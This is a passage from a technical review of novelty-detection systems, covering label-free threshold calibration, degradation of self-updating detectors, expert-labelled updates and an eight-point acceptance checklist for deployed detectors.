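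Labels are hard to avoid when setting the threshold. Balachandran proves that drift and an influx of novel inputs can produce identical unlabelled data, so any method that controls false alarms without labels must sometimes miss novel inputs. Balachandran's method, CDC, limits the share of all recent inputs that the detector flags. If at most 5% of them are novel and the detector flags no more than 9.5%, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 10%, even if every flag is false. In tests with a 10% limit, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, but CDC's detection rate was typically only 67% of that achieved with an ideal threshold.

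Detectors that update themselves from their own decisions can also become less reliable. Some store the inputs that look most novel and compare later inputs with them. Balachandran found that when novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs were actually known, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163. Checking each addition against a fixed set of trusted known inputs prevented this drop.

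Expert labels are a safer basis for updates. Vishwakarma and colleagues use them to adjust the threshold during operation while keeping the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts below a set limit. *ASAT* (2025) also updates the score, but it assumes that the experts label correctly and leaves detecting shifting conditions to future work. With any method, new calibration data needs a trusted source, because a few planted images can move the threshold.

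### An acceptance checklist

Someone judging a finished detector should ask for evidence that:

1. The threshold comes from known data that nobody used to train the network, fit the score or choose between scores, and the supplier states how many inputs it contains.
2. The false-alarm rate is acceptable in the worst class, not only on average.
3. The miss rate comes from novel classes that resemble the known ones and played no part in training or tuning.
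4. The expected daily flags and the share of them that are real match the operator's own traffic and staff.
5. Testers attacked the whole system in both directions and reported both error rates at the deployed threshold, including for an attacker who has the parameters.
6. The response to a flag is acceptable when the flag is false, when an attacker causes it on purpose and when the review queue is full.
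7. Staff regularly label a random sample of accepted inputs as well as flagged ones.
8. A named person decides when to recalibrate, using data from a trusted source, and can restore the previous threshold.
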